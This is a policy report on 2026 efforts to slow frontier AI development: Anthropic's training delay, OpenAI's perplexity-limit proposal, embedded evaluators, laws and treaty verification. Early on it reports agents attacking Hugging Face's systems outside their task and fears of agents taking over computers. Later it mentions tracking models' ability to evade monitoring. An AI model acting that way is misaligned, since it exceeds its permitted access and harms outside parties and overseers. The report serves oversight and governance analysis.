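In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's training pause that summer lasted several weeks and was the second to become public, after OpenAI's. Each company had its own incident to investigate, so the similar pauses were not necessarily imitation.

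On 12 September Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing, meaning slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar tendencies could take over computers across the internet.

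He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the step involving evaluators. The other steps need agreement from others, and Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Competition law is one obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

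When Anthropic's head called for an AI slowdown, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). But some other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't keep AI safe by themselves.

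Nine hours is very fast for a norm to spread, and Amodei's essay may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had published its own call for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had also just quit the industry, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". The slowdown the companies endorsed was also a coordinated one, so none of them had to slow down until the others did. The promise on evaluators is better evidence that OpenAI followed Anthropic, because it is specific and OpenAI can carry it out alone.

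### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before the company trains it for particular tasks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment.

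After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, modelled both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that the 42-day training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic put off a training run without stopping its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them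 in January.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with every new model and interrupts the use of each model to help build the next.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The first row also assumes the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has called the wait an experiment.

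Amodei describes the six-week delay as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change the date when somebody builds dangerous AI.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would need adequate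 safeguards before each increase.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one earlier that month. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If the pieces that actually came next had the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

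Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct piece of text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has stayed useful while many tests of AI have become obsolete, which is one attraction of using it.

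On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's proposal to limit the pace of AI and offered to work on shared measures. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan illustrated this with figures for OpenAI's own models, reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026).

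| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looks worse without making it weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never used the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

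Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

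In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit could slow progress. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially since a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into improvements it doesn't cover.

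### Why rivals who both want to slow down may still disagree

Companies can agree on slowing down and still disagree about how, because each method sets some of them back more than others. In the invented payoffs below, company A prefers a limit on pretraining and company B prefers a waiting period, but both would rather have either rule than none.

| Rule | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
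| Both accept a limit on pretraining | 4 | 3 |
| Both accept a waiting period | 3 | 4 |
| They don't agree | 1 | 1 |

Neither company gains by breaking an agreement here, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But each has a reason to hold out for the rule it prefers, and they may end up with no agreement. A pretraining limit would most hurt a company whose main strength is pretraining, while a waiting period would most hurt one that relies heavily on its own models for research. Outsiders don't know enough about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased work to say which would lose more under either rule.

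Kaplan's reply can be explained without self-interest, though. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that perplexity ignores later training and makes companies difficult to compare. Larsen and colleagues, who work for neither company, share several of Kaplan's concerns. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods during a slowdown and could catch up quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. They would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the companies could improve a flawed rule later.

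The companies also describe the danger differently. Altman and Brockman want to limit the gap between AI and people, whereas Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. A measure that suits one aim may be a poor guide to the other.

### Is it worth going first?

Critics of unilateral restraint say that it hands the lead to less careful companies or to China. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), argues that stopping alone is a bad choice for a careful company that thinks, for example, that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company keeps up with the race but only a 60 percent chance if it leaves the race to others.

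Suppose instead that rivals might follow, with probability *f*, and that a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 90 percent. Stopping is then better if 90*f* + 60(1 − *f*) is more than 80, which requires *f* to be more than two thirds. A company that thinks *f* is lower should keep going and ask for a common rule, which is roughly what Anthropic does. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when one company holds back, but this achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

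Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. He wants chip export controls to protect the rest. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

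Another objection is that restraint serves the leader's commercial interest. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days when it announced the delay, and its shares rose by 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed, but investors didn't panic. Amodei's theory predicts that careful companies will do well, so the gain doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that market rewards will spread only the careful practices that are profitable.

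A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they don't know when the next run would otherwise have started. Others replied that faking a delay would risk exposure by a whistleblower and waste the company's reputation for very little gain. Moving more than 100 people to other work is also harder to explain as part of the normal schedule.

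Lifland's objection that the measures are too small seems right for the training delay taken by itself. But the group sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one. Anthropic will find out which projects need its newest model and how much work it can do without that model. Rivals may also find a short wait easier to copy than a long one.

### What rivals have done

By 5 December, no rival had publicly matched the training delay or the waiting period. Five days is a short time to reorganise a company's research, so this is weak evidence about the second essay's effect. But nearly three months had passed since the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. In that time OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed. OpenAI had also said in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough, as it had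 done before. That commitment responds to the risks of OpenAI's own systems and doesn't depend on what Anthropic does.

The available figures show companies improving their models faster. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Neither figure isolates the weeks after the September essay, so neither can show whether the endorsements changed anything.

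Companies have been more willing to copy openness. OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. In November it published the log-perplexity of 13 models, although Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked him and remarked that Anthropic had shared less. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures and said he was "responding in kind", an unusually plain acknowledgement that a company was following a rival.

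## What makes a promise costly to break?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish those figures, and either company could stop at any time without penalty. A promise is harder to abandon if outsiders can see the breach and somebody can punish it. Governments have tried to build monitoring and punishment into many of their treaties, so research on treaties is the broadest evidence on whether these measures work.

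### What treaties achieve

Steven Hoffman, a professor of law and global health in Toronto, spent ten years collecting that research with colleagues. He writes for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, he explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* The team put those results on a common scale and averaged them, a method called meta-analysis.

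Hoffman and colleagues (2022) found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were trade and finance treaties, which consistently worked. In other areas, such as human rights, security and the environment, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend more use of enforcement.

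The exception for trade fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, because trading partners can punish a broken promise with tariffs of their own. When a government tortures its own citizens, other governments suffer no direct harm, so they have less reason to respond.

Enforcement can happen outside the courts. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol for a related review, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. Hoffman and colleagues found signs that successful treaties worked through socialisation, in which governments absorb one another's expectations, rather than through slower legal processes. This suggests that treaties often need norms to work at all, so the study doesn't show that law works where norms fail.

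But averaging such different studies can mislead. One study may measure exports in dollars and another how often police beat prisoners. Exports are easier to count. A human rights treaty may also prompt monitors to look harder and find more abuse, which would make a useful treaty look harmful. Governments choose which treaties to join and which to enforce, so enforcement may partly reflect that they already cared about the subject. Researchers have evaluated only a tiny share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

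Nearly every country joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child within a few years, which left hardly any non-members for comparison. That makes it hard to test the claim in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* that the convention probably caused a rise in child labour.

One voluntary code did no better. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a code that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that after four years, most of the well-informed people asked in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy. Most of those asked in an earlier study, after eleven months, had said the same. The later study explains this using three conditions that Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen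 proposed for treaties with social aims. Participants need incentives that match their own interests, institutions have to encourage compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups have to push for action. AI promises already have campaigners behind them, but until recently there were almost no institutions to encourage compliance or punish breaches.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers see only part of an AI company's work. Testers with black-box access, the most limited kind, can send a model questions and read its answers. Those with white-box access can also examine its weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, where they observe models during training, follow decisions about them and question staff. They can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments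 and report incidents.

Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting company, in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

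Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture fits this standard badly. Anthropic pays it directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

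METR fits the standard better. It relies mainly on donations, has never taken money from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it makes significant free use of AI companies' models for its research and engineering.

The terms of publication matter as much as the money. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only one internal report. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a deeper study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of how training was going, and it interviewed researchers. Evaluators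 with more access also see more that a company wants to keep from its rivals, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on hidden evidence. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto findings and can redact only material in categories agreed beforehand. However, Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

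The deeper access did reveal information the public didn't have. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

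In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reader of the public report couldn't have checked this. We don't know whether the finding changed anything Anthropic did.

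SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay, published a month before METR's team moved in, says that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

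The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank. METR can only publish what it finds or walk out. A public walkout would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that its shares trade on the stock market, so shutting METR out would do the company some harm. The auditors that the White House Accord requires may have even less leverage, because the companies they audit will hire them.

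A single company's evaluators also can't show how that company compares with its rivals. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. METR had begun to address this earlier in the year with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

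### A federal review with confidential rules

Inspection by the US government is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Newsday (2026) reports that he had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he feared it would endanger America's lead. The White House said it was interested in models with advanced hacking abilities and was not overseeing all new models.

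| | METR at Anthropic | Federal review |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During development and internal use | Up to 30 days before public release |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Taxpayers |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | Yes |
| What the public learns | METR's conclusions, with some evidence removed | Little, because the framework is confidential |

Government reviewers don't depend on a company's goodwill to keep operating, and they may know secrets about weapons or foreign hackers that METR doesn't. But they arrive late, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened before the period the federal review covers, while companies were testing models or using them internally.

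Critics mostly objected to the secrecy and to the government's discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that the director of the National Security Agency could target companies the administration dislikes, such as Anthropic, when selecting models.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups from both left and right asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups accepted that the government may have to withhold some details. But they argued that secret rules shared only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, make it easier for the industry to capture its regulator, and leave Congress to write a law without seeing the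 existing system.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the review to create a norm, because people can't share an expectation they don't know about. Anthropic's redactions hid the evidence behind METR's conclusions, whereas the confidential framework hides the standard itself, so outsiders can't tell what a company had to do to pass.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Neither kind of inspection requires a company to act on what inspectors find. Several governments have therefore written parts of the companies' promises into law. The safety framework began as an idea at METR, then became company policy at Anthropic in 2023 and a joint promise in Seoul in 2024. California made it a legal duty in September 2025 with SB 53.

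SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes it harder for a company to hide a breach.

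California's SB 53 lets the state punish a company that ignores its own framework, but the company still largely decides what the framework requires. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not forbid this.

| Law | In force | Whom the main duties cover | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
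| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

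Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The chemical industry's experience with outside auditors is discouraging, but those auditors worked for a trade association's programme and had no legal backing.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is always less than 0.2 percent of revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, or about $190 million a week, it is at most 0.01 percent. If delaying a model by a week to finish its safety tests cost that company just 1 percent of the week's sales, it would lose $1.9 million, which is more than the fine. The EU could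 fine the same company up to $300 million.

Breaking a law costs a company more than the fine. A company that breaks a voluntary promise can explain that circumstances have changed, as several did, but one that breaks a law may have to defend itself in public against a state's attorney general, and injured customers can use the violation as evidence in their own lawsuits. Directors and large customers also tend to take a legal duty more seriously than a promise in a blog post. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but nobody has measured them for AI.

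The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary, recognised way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, share it with the Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. That last commitment is close to the Seoul promise that several companies later weakened, except that a regulator now reads the companies' reasoning.

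OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. But the Act still binds companies that refuse the code, so Meta has to meet its duties when it offers its models in Europe and find its own way of proving that it does. A company that stays out of the Paris Call, by contrast, has no duty to show that it follows the Call.

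Laws can change too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Amodei instead wants Congress to pass a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of the existing laws limits that pace.

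### Checking another country

A law that limited the pace of development in one country would do little to reassure another. American and Chinese officials, for example, can't subpoena laboratories in each other's countries. An agreement between the two would need verification, which is easiest for physical things.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. A run that reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations then needs

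10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for a single chip. With 100,000 chips it would take a month, and with 1,000 it would take almost eight years. A site with 100,000 of these chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

| What to check | How inspectors could check it | What might escape them |
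|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, a register of serial numbers, signals that confirm a chip's location | Smuggled chips and secret domestic production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Many small sites working together, or a hidden military site |
| Training runs | Computer logs and saved copies of the weights, parts of which inspectors recalculate | Runs on undeclared chips |
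| Research methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most new ideas |

Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But smugglers have moved many restricted chips into China, and Huawei makes its own.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors could check a training run. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of its current weights. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would pick some saved copies and repeat short stretches of training. If their results didn't match, the developer must have used the chips for something else. Inspectors could do this on a computer that both sides trust, without taking the model away.

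In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter draft treaty. It would forbid training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations and would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips in sites that inspectors monitor. The limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, partly because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

The main weakness of counting chips is that it misses improvements in training methods. Researchers can develop better methods on modest equipment, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high in three years. Reinforcement learning is another problem because models spend much of it answering questions, which looks a lot like serving customers. A country could also skip the training by stealing a finished model's weights. Inspectors mostly see what a government declares, as they did with Russia's chemical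 weapons. Theory suggests that the longer a breach stays hidden, the weaker an agreement becomes.

Governments also have reason to refuse inspectors, because inspections can be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. An inspector in an AI data centre could steal something more valuable than military information. Methods like Shavit's are designed to reduce that risk by confirming one fact about a training run and revealing as little else as possible, but nobody has tried them between rival states.

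### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Companies in the same country could try to reassure each other without a treaty or a new law by agreeing to slow down together, but this could be illegal. The American Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. When rivals jointly delay their products, customers have less to choose from, whatever the rivals' motives.

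Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement not to compete. In the 1970s an American engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the lowest bidder might build something dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers couldn't overrule it.

Regulators also have reason to suspect companies that agree to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. That agreement made cars dirtier. An official who reads that AI companies have agreed to limit their progress can't immediately tell whether the agreement protects the public or harms it.

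A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times New York's fine for a first violation of its AI safety law. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so a safety agreement made in public would more likely lead to a civil case. But customers can sue for three times their losses, and the risk alone may lead a company's lawyers to advise against talking to a rival.

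The simplest remedy is a law that orders every developer to slow down, since companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. Congress could also write an exemption from competition law. The Defense Production Act already lets companies make certain agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against competition claims. Or companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. That can take months, and private customers could still sue whatever the department answers.

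Companies that share information about dangers run much less risk of breaking competition law than companies that agree to slow down. In 2014 the American competition authorities announced that companies are unlikely to break the law by warning each other of hacking threats, and they could issue a similar statement about AI incidents. An exemption for slowing down would need tighter limits. If three leading companies could legally agree on a maximum speed of development, they could choose one that suits them and keeps newcomers behind, so officials would have to supervise the agreement and let it expire.

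### Would strict countries fall behind?

Opponents of binding rules argue that a country which restrains its own developers gives developers in other countries an advantage. Trump and several American companies make this argument about China, and European companies make it about the United States.

Many rules, though, apply to any company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. The EU AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. A large enough market can even set the standard for the world, because companies often prefer to build one product that meets the strictest rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. But companies sometimes withhold products instead, as Meta did in 2024 when it held back some of its new models from Europe and blamed the regulatory environment there.

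Research on pollution suggests that strict rules often put companies at only a small competitive disadvantage. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules reduce trade and employment somewhat in polluting industries, but much less than other differences between countries do. The current AI laws should cost companies even less, since they mostly require documents, reports and audits from those with over $500 million in revenue. China also regulates its own developers, so they face such costs too.

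These replies don't work for a limit on speed. The Brussels effect depends on sales, and a foreign developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research sells nothing. A government can't keep out an open-weight model by banning it, because anyone can download a copy. And six weeks of delay is a far greater burden on a leading developer than an audit. Supporters of a speed limit reply that the United States could slow down while its lead lasts and use export controls to protect that lead, as Amodei proposes, or could make its limit conditional on China accepting one too. Under the second approach, American developers wouldn't have to slow down alone, but they wouldn't slow down at all until the two governments had agreed on how to check each other's compliance.
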